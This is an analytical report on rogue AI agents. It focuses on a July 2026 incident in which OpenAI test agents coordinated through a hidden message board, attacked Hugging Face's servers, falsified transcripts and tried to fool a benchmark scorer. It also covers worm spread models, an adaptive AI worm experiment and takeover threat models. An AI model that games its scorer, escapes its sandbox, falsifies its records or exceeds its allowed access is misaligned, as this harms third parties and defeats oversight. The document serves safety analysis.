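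Pass-or-fail verdicts can also hide progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models tried to reproduce a published experiment, a debate game in which one of two players lies to a judge. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed. But checking each attempt against 14 requirements showed that the models had been improving since GPT-3.5. Some later attempts came very close, with errors such as a missing minus sign that made the liar cooperate with its opponent. This was a single task with three attempts per model, chosen as an illustration. Rogue agents could also get better at hiding without anyone noticing. A company that catches every one won't know that they are getting harder to catch unless it records how long each search takes.

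How long weak strategy would protect anyone depends on how much agents have to improve and how fast they are improving. If an agent needs k times its present strategic ability to evade a security team, and that ability doubles every D months, the protection lasts for

T = D × log₂ k

months. If k is 8, the protection lasts nine months at the three-month doubling time of TasteVal's compute multiplier, but almost four years at the 14.6-month doubling time of its final results. Neither is a forecast, because both trends come from research without an opponent and the value of k is a guess. In early 2026 METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, which is closer to the shorter figure.

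## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test case

Most evidence on agents' strategy comes from exercises in which only a score was at stake. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. The attack grew out of a benchmark task with an automatic scorer, but it took planning and teamwork that no benchmark had required.

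### From an exercise to an attack

On 26 August OpenAI published its account of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reports the findings of an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

The exercise was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 security tasks. Each task gives the agent a flaw in a piece of software, which it has to use to retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, each in a sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

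The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the named flaw could not give access to the string. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the discussion.

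Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a shared service for installing software. One agent used the service to post a request for help, and others replied. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July, and roughly 700 of those agents joined the attack.

| Date (UTC) | Events |
|---|---|
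| 7–8 July | OpenAI starts the exercise. One agent sets up the main message board. |
| 9 July | Agents confirm a general way to work out the hidden string for any task. They gain freer access to the internet and start several research projects. |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login details exposed online and shares them. |
| 11 July | Agents extract confidential data from Hugging Face's servers in the early morning and run their own commands there by the afternoon. |
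| 12 July | Most agents on the board stop at about 01:30. Others extend their control over Hugging Face's systems. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems leads OpenAI to discover that its agents attacked Hugging Face. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

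There had been warnings. Agents in training had left one another messages through the same kind of service since May. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's responders to an earlier run of the exercise in which agents were doing this, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage on 4 July, which wiped the old messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

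### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits. OpenAI set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate. The investigation did not cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the origin of the behaviour in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls.

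Within that scope, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts by their third visit, including the agents' written reasoning. To check for gaps, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more, so few participants can be missing. If they had stopped at the second visit, their account would have been much milder, because their transcripts then covered only about 30% of the relevant activity and they had not yet discovered how large the agents' projects were or that agents had falsified records.

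The investigators had more text than anyone could read in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, did most of the reading. They caught it making mistakes and uncritically adopting the point of view of the agents it was describing, and they can't rule out that it misled them. They could not experiment on the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI also has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The dates and the number of agents are therefore more reliable than claims about the agents' motives.

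### How a tidy task became a messy one

The exercise had most of the six properties of a well-specified task. The string was either right or wrong, an agent could keep trying until its budget ran out, nobody was defending the target, and the job ended when the agent submitted an answer. Even so, many of the tasks had no legitimate solution.

Within an hour of the board's first message, an agent had proposed a way to work out the string for any task without attacking the target. Cotra recounts in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra* that another agent, whose own task was solvable, confirmed within four hours that the method worked. But the agents had concluded from the paper that introduced the benchmark that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the named flaw. An agent could check the string, but it couldn't check whether the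 scorer would accept how it had got the string, because submitting an answer ended its run.

The agents responded with research. They tried to replace impossible targets with solvable ones, learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and falsify the records they thought it would read. None of this was in their instructions. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It had inherited the notes of the agent that founded the board, which had the same task but less budget left. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

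The agents also developed rules for working together. Shared resources had owners, and an agent could put a plan on hold or veto it. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, a teammate looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over. Other cases went worse, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence for consent.

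Some experiments could benefit only other agents. To learn about the scorer, an agent had to submit its answer and arrange for information to reach the board after its run ended. Doing this could spoil its score. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them to volunteer. Many thought that merely having seen the worked-out string would disqualify them, so they had little to lose. One agent with a very large budget left also agreed, reasoning that its chances were probably near zero. The agent that first proposed these experiments backed out of its own because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

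The results were mixed. By 13 July the agents had built solvable versions of many targets but had not managed to put them into use. They had learned the beginning of the command that started the scorer. They had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, though all the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the falsification it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs.

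Wijk and colleagues think the group probably reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached even with much more time. They found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, because the agents never found a general way past the scorer. But the agents chose their own subgoals, divided the work and pursued it for days, so it is no longer safe to assume that agents can do this only when a person plans the project.

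### Where the agents' judgement failed

OpenAI's version of the exercise did not check how an agent had found the string, so any of the agents could have submitted it on 9 July and passed. They feared that it did check, which was a reasonable conclusion to draw from the paper. Waiting also seemed harmless, because an agent could always submit the same string at the end of its budget. But most of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and many probably never got to submit anything.

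The decision to attack Hugging Face is harder to defend as strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or get access to it, and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many had no clear idea of how Hugging Face's systems would help with either. The coordinator thought it possible but unlikely that Hugging Face was hosting the exercise's targets, and sent agents to look anyway. They found no connection. The agents succeeded in hacking Hugging Face, but this did not give them a way to fool the scorer. This fits METR's earlier finding that agents were much weaker at strategy than at technical work.

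The agents also gave little thought to whether people would notice them. They often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but searches of the transcripts found only rare, weak attempts to hide from humans. In one of the clearest, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent description. When Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a competent intruder would have suspected that someone had noticed, but one of the remaining agents guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

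The agents' scruples were also inconsistent. One agent asked the board whether it could politely email a researcher for access to a private dataset. Another agent, which went by the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face login details, vetoed the email as social engineering. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

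Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents didn't seem to think even "one or two steps ahead" about what humans would do, but doubts that this is a fixed weakness. The same kinds of model give people relationship advice, so they can reason about people when the situation calls for it. The agents planned around an automatic scorer because the paper described one. If it had described human reviewers, Cotra thinks the agents would probably have tried just as ambitiously to fool them. Nobody has tested this. If Cotra is right, the incident shows what these agents paid attention to but is much weaker evidence of how well they could hide if they tried.

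The agents' carelessness didn't get them caught quickly, either. Forlini reports that OpenAI took a week to find out that its agents had breached Hugging Face. The discovery followed an alert about later activity by agents inside OpenAI's own systems. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model. They had found material that the earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

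### What favoured the agents

Few rogue agents would have such good conditions. So many agents were working in parallel that only a small share had to find the board, and the rest could then use what any of them discovered. OpenAI supplied the computing power and sometimes allowed the models far more reasoning than its products do. It had also switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous security work, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The login details were already exposed online. Hugging Face did not shut the agents out until about two days after they first extracted data from its servers.

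Some of the agents' skill at breaking rules also came from mistakes in training. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating by accident. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned the reward. Agents had also practised using improvised message boards. But Cotra points out that training could not have rewarded the whole plan of the attack directly, since the agents had never done anything like it.

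The agents also did not need much of what a full escape requires, because the models kept running on OpenAI's hardware. Any group that depends on someone else's machines is vulnerable to being interrupted, and the interruption on 12 July removed all eleven agents that the investigators had identified as the attack's most important coordinators.

Events after 13 July are less clear because no outsider has investigated them. OpenAI says agents gained administrator control of a group of its research servers on 19 July and that it began stopping the runs the same day. Its report mentions no stolen weights. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, argues that the public evidence is consistent with agents having copied their own weights or set up a lasting rogue deployment inside OpenAI, but he doubts that they did either. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes this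 argument.

### Competing readings

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity after the investigation, said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra compared it with the cheating seen six months earlier, when a typical case was a single agent editing the tests it had to pass. The new incident involved far more agents, more cooperation, longer plans and more deception. Cotra argued that another jump of this size might motivate agents to set up a covert rogue deployment inside an AI company, and expected them to be able to do so within about six months. From there, they could bring in newer models, disable the systems meant to detect them, and slowly gain control as the company handed over more of its work. Platformer reported that Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, also found the cooperation alarming and worried that AI systems coordinate better and much faster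 than people.

Cotra's six-month forecast applies only to the first step, the covert deployment. Cotra made it at the end of August 2026, so it runs until about the end of February 2027. One reader listed possible routes to a takeover, such as a sudden robot coup or the release of a biological agent, and objected that most would not be available within six months, but the forecast does not require a takeover by then.

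The 50% is an impression of how far along the incident was, not a probability. Its accuracy depends on what the remaining steps require. If agents mostly need a reason to hide from people, the distance may be short, since the July agents put a lot of work into deceiving a scorer. If they need to outwit people who are actively searching for them, the incident is weak evidence, because nobody was looking for the agents during most of it.

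A less dramatic reading is that the agents were cheating on a test on an enormous scale. Astral Codex Ten quotes a description of the incident as a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that the behavior need not be described as rogue agency, because communicating and hiding information are useful to any system trying very hard to complete a task. The agents' stated motives and their focus on unsolved tasks support this reading.

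It is harder to explain why agents helped others after giving up on their own scores, or why 66 of the 100 classified agents showed a broader interest in gaining login details and shared infrastructure. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an approved tool, and it plausibly believes the agents helped each other because that habit spread to unapproved channels. Some critics complained that accounts of the incident treat the agents too much like people. Cotra agrees that the agents' drives are in many ways alien, but replies that their written reasoning contains explicit plans and detailed hypotheses about the scorer, so it makes sense to say they had goals.

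The task-driven reading fits the clear-goal argument. Even if it is correct, it is not very reassuring, because these agents broke into a company for a test score.

OpenAI also treats the incident as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. It calls the circumstances an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It says the agents were trying to find solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues report that this was the main motive of only about 30% of the agents they classified, while about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer. An agent that steals an answer key knows what it is looking for and can tell when it has found it. The agents made a poor choice when they broke into one company in the hope of learning about another company's scorer, which is a much more open-ended project.

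The word "outlier" seems inconsistent with the rest of OpenAI's report, which describes message boards in May and June, an earlier takeover of the same software service, and another intrusion by agents running on a different model. OpenAI also says that it is difficult to ensure every training problem can be solved as intended, so impossible tasks are likely to recur. Ethan Perez, who leads the alignment team at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, said that no AI company has a robust solution to these problems, according to Platformer.

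OpenAI's evidence about safeguards is stronger. In its preliminary tests, the set-up it uses in its products could make models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the exercise. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If these results hold up, an agent in one of OpenAI's products is much less likely to start such an attack, and a similar attack from inside OpenAI would probably not go unnoticed for a week. But these safeguards affect how willing the agents are to attack and how closely someone watches them, so they don't protect against an equally capable model that someone else runs without them.

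## How much strategy harmful autonomy needs

The agents that attacked Hugging Face planned badly and still ran code on 41 of its servers, so some harm clearly doesn't require good strategy. The safety-margin argument and the clear-goal argument both treat harmful autonomy as one thing, but it has at least four levels:

| Level | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Local damage | An agent wipes a hospital's computers | Nothing, once the damage has happened |
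| A self-sustaining population | Copies spread across neglected devices | Copies die out faster than they found new ones |
| A population that resists removal | Copies outlast a coordinated international search | Defenders who keep adapting |
| Lasting control over institutions | Agents decide what a government does, and people can't reverse it | People taking the decisions back |

The levels rank how much the agents have to sustain, not how much harm they do. Local damage can be enormous. For example, the self-copying program NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage in 2017, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026).

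### Worms spread without judgement

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a computer worm as a program that runs on its own and spreads fully working copies of itself to other machines. A rogue AI agent that copied itself would meet this definition, but so do programs that can't plan.

On 2 November 1988, a worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, began to spread across the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. It had a short, fixed list of ways to break in and could infect only two kinds of machine. It was running at Cornell by about 5 p.m. and at Stanford by 9 p.m., and it eventually reached thousands of computers. It was also badly designed, because one copy in seven never checked whether the machine already had a copy, so copies piled up until machines slowed down or crashed. Two people at Berkeley discovered the worm when they noticed an unusual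 load on one machine.

The Mirai botnet of 2016 was cruder and spread much further. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under a single controller. Mirai got into cheap internet-connected devices with factory-set or publicly known passwords. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that it started from a single server, doubled every 76 minutes in its early hours, infected 65,000 devices on its first day and peaked at over 600,000. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* concludes that novice techniques can capture enough weak devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets. People chose what Mirai attacked, but spreading it required no decisions.

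### The growth threshold

A population of copies grows if each copy founds, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. One can write this average as

R = a × v × s × L

where a is the number of machines a copy tries each day, v is the share of those that are vulnerable and not already infected, s is the chance of taking over such a machine and starting a copy there, and L is the number of days a copy lasts. If a copy tries 10 machines a day, 5% of them are vulnerable, 40% of attacks on those succeed and the copy lasts 10 days, then R is 2 and each generation is twice as large as the one before.

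Defenders can reduce all four factors. Repairing flaws lowers v, faster detection lowers L, and dividing a network into sections lowers a, because each infected machine can then reach fewer others. If defenders in the example repaired half of the vulnerable machines and halved the time a copy lasts, R would fall to 0.5, and the population would die out even though some attacks still succeeded. A population of 1,000 would produce about 500 new copies, which would produce 250, and so on, for a total of about 1,000 more.

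Defenders used several of these methods against the worm in 1988. The research institute SRI shut down more than 120 machines, and Berkeley researchers published interim steps for halting the worm less than 12 hours after its discovery. Some sites disconnected from the internet, which protected them but, as Spafford observes, also kept them from receiving the instructions for stopping it.

R also falls without any effort from defenders, because the vulnerable machines run out. If Mirai had kept doubling every 76 minutes from a single device, it would have had about 500,000 after a day, so its growth must have slowed well before then. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* gives about 100,000 infections at the end of February 2017, three months after the peak, so the botnet was halving roughly every five weeks. R was below 1 by then, though 100,000 devices is still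 a large botnet.

Judgement can change the factors in the formula, though it isn't one of them. An agent that picks its targets well raises v, and one that avoids attention raises L. A population with many weak machines in reach can pass the threshold without either skill.

### What an adaptive agent changes

An ordinary worm exploits a list of known flaws, so defenders can stop it by repairing them, which brings v close to zero. Guan and colleagues built a worm that instead used an AI agent to examine each machine it reached and devise an attack for it. The agent ran on an open-weight model from 2025, small enough for a single GPU. The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, office computers and small devices.

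On average the worm gained full control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them (62% of the network), in a chain of up to seven generations. It also attacked three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Given published information about those flaws, it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Fixing one flaw, or even every flaw known when the worm was released, would therefore not have stopped it.

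The test conditions strongly favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or intrusion detection. This made v nearly 100% at the start, which would not happen in a real network. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find rare weak machines in a well-protected network or survive active monitoring. They also left out features that would have helped it hide.

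The worm was also slow. It needed about five days to reach half the network because each target took hundreds of requests to the model. In the formula, adaptation raises v but lowers a, so it doesn't necessarily raise R. An agent that can break into ten times as many kinds of machine but tries a tenth as many per day doesn't have a higher R. Faster or more efficient models would change this.

An AI worm also needs hardware that ordinary worms don't. Five machines on the network had GPUs, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their model queries to copies on machines with GPUs. Guan and colleagues emphasise that losing any one machine would not stop the worm, but a defender who removed every GPU would leave the remaining copies without a working model. The main experiments did not fully test this dependence, because the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of processors. In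 a separate test, the worm set up a working model on a new GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts (69%).

An agent can avoid the hardware problem by continuing to use a company's model. It then has to copy only the text files that make it distinct, which may take up about 50 kilobytes, and can download its scaffolding separately if that is publicly available. This makes copying almost trivial, and many more machines could host a copy. The company can cut the copies off if it can tell them apart from its other customers, but they might then switch to another provider.

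### A person can supply the strategy

A human can make the decisions that an agent makes badly. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

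People made most of the strategic decisions. They chose the targets and decided whether to go from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen login details to get further into a network, and which data to take. These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

The people also had to check Claude's work, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work. An agent acting alone would have based its next steps on those false reports. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though that finding was about 2025 models.

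Only the human operators needed to know the operation's harmful aim or see the whole plan. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and their software divided each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own.

If people do 10–20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations, provided they can find enough worthwhile targets. Agents' weakness at strategy therefore offers little protection against capable criminals or spies, who can supply the strategy themselves. It may still limit an agent that nobody is directing. An operation directed by people also has weak points that a rogue agent's would not have. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, and police can arrest people.

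A person can also supply a strategy once and then lose control of it. While the 1988 worm was spreading, Morris phoned a friend, who posted an anonymous warning with brief instructions for stopping it. Because the worm had overloaded machines and networks, the warning took well over 24 hours to get through. By then other people had worked out how to stop the worm.

### A plan can come ready-made

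Guan and colleagues supplied much of their worm's strategy themselves. Small models tend to repeat attacks that have already failed, attempt a later stage before finishing an earlier one, and lose passwords they found a few dozen steps earlier. To compensate, the researchers wrote software that divided each attack into stages, kept a record of discoveries, instructed the agent to abandon an approach after repeated failures, and stopped two copies from attacking the same machine. Ready-made tools handled most of the copying.

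What order to work in and when to stop are strategic decisions, but here neither depended much on the model's judgement. Guan and colleagues found that two-thirds of failed break-ins came from faulty attack code after the agent had already picked a suitable approach. They conclude that precision limited the worm more than strategy did. This is true of their worm, but partly because their software made so many of the strategic decisions. It doesn't show that the model could have made those decisions itself.

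Anyone who obtains such software, including a rogue agent, also gets the plan. The software only needs to be written once, and a strong model could help write it for a weak one.

A ready-made plan covers only situations that its author foresaw, and one defense can stop every copy that follows it. About a day after the 1988 worm appeared, researchers at Purdue University found a simple change to a computer that prevented infection, and it worked everywhere because all the copies behaved alike. An AI worm might be less uniform. Guan and colleagues' agent rewrote its own code several times after failed attacks, so the researchers didn't trust its logs and checked each machine separately.

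### Many tries in place of judgement

An agent that can't tell which of 1,000 plans will work can try them all. If each has a 0.1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

A good strategist might have found the right plan at once, but repeated attempts lead to the same outcome if failures have no consequences. Having many agents helped at OpenAI because each could use what the others discovered.

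But tries are often not independent, because something they have in common may make them all fail. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a method can't work against a particular company and a 10% chance that it works about once in 100 tries. The average chance per try is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is now about 10% instead of 63%, and ten times as many tries would barely raise it. In 1988 the worm attacked machines at the University of Pennsylvania 210 times in 12 hours and never got in, because none of them had the flaws it could use. Copies of one AI model probably share many blind spots too.

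Failures can also alert the defenders. If each failed try has a 1% chance of leading someone to close the way in, an agent with a 0.1% chance per try has only about a 9% chance of ever succeeding, however long it continues:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

Adaptation makes attempts more independent, since a copy that starts over may try a different approach. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, 44% of break-in attempts succeeded, and other copies retried the machines where earlier attempts had failed. This appears to be the experiment behind the 53% success rate in Clark's newsletter. The 53% probably weights each machine equally, while the 44% counts every attempt and so gives more weight to machines that were harder to break into. If attempts had been independent, five at each machine would have captured about 94% of the network, but the worm captured 70% in a week. It may have run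 short of time, but its progress also slowed as the remaining machines were mostly difficult ones.

Making many attempts can replace judgement when an AI needs only one success, such as finding one poorly secured system. It works far less well for staying hidden, where one failure may be enough to lose. If each of 1,000 hidden copies independently has a 0.1% chance of giving itself away in a given month, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Whether this matters depends on how much investigators can learn about the other 999 from the one they find.

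Natural selection could also partly replace planning. If copies differ and pass their differences on, the ones that last longest will leave the most descendants, even if no copy understands why. Antonakakis and April describe how variants of Mirai evolved and competed for vulnerable devices, but people wrote those variants after its code became public. Nobody has seen AI agents evolve this way outside a laboratory.

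### Outlasting defenders who adapt

None of the three substitutes works as well against a serious effort to remove the copies. Defenders can study the ready-made plan in a captured copy, trace each failed attack to the machine it came from, and look for the humans who direct the operation. To survive, the copies have to change their habits before the defenders recognise them, and differ enough from each other that finding one doesn't expose the rest. That requires predicting an opponent, which was among agents' weakest skills in early 2026.

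Human strategists can recover from a takedown. In 2021 police from eight countries seized the servers of a criminal network called Emotet and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again. Emotet had people who could rebuild it, so its return is better evidence that defenders can fail than that autonomous agents could defeat them.

A population of agents that runs on neglected devices and does little harm might never face such an effort, so R could stay above 1 for years without much strategy. If the agents started to steal on a large scale, they would need more strategy.

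### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the main proponents of the view that capable agents would still fall far short of controlling institutions. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that talk of "superintelligence" confuses capability with power. Roughly, capability is how well a system performs tasks, and power is how much it can change the world around it. For example, an agent may be better at hacking than any human but have no authority to approve a budget or command soldiers.

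On this view, human power comes from tools rather than raw intelligence, and people can limit an AI system's power without limiting its capability. They can audit and monitor it, give it only the access each job needs, and install automatic cut-offs. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's later restatement, adds that many of these limits lie outside the system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If so, rogue agents trying to take over a government would have no great advantage in two of the skills they would need most.

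Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence just means being good at getting what one wants in many areas of life, Stalin would have to count as the cleverest human in history. Stalin's power depended on the many people who carried out his orders, and an AI copy on a stolen server starts with no such people.

People who worry about replication largely agree that an AI that can survive on its own can't necessarily take over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists autonomous replication as only one of several capabilities relevant to loss of control, including deception, and attributes the danger to their combination. The person who compared rogue agents to insurgents thought taking over would probably require much greater abilities, many more resources, or AI that already had important military roles.

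The distinction between capability and power is most convincing for institutions. It is much less reassuring about local damage or self-sustaining populations, since Mirai spread and did damage without authority over anyone. External limits also have to exist in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare society to withstand such harms instead of restricting the technology. Yet they also discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in this preparation in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

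Institutions can also give agents power they could never have won on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer direct important decisions. The passive kind requires no strategy from any agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that fairly limited systems can create difficult control problems if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions.

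Such losses can be partial. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a company might lose control of some of its servers while its directors could still order the power shut off.

An agent therefore need not reach the four levels in order. One that works inside an AI company could gain lasting influence there without ever copying itself, because the company would supply its hardware, its access and eventually some authority. It would then need to keep people's trust while misusing that authority, possibly for years. This would take more skill at predicting people than anything a worm does, and the agent would have to do it under whatever monitoring the company had. There is little evidence on whether agents could do this. Uuk and colleagues judge loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible based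 on the research they reviewed, but they attribute this to immature tests rather than low risk.
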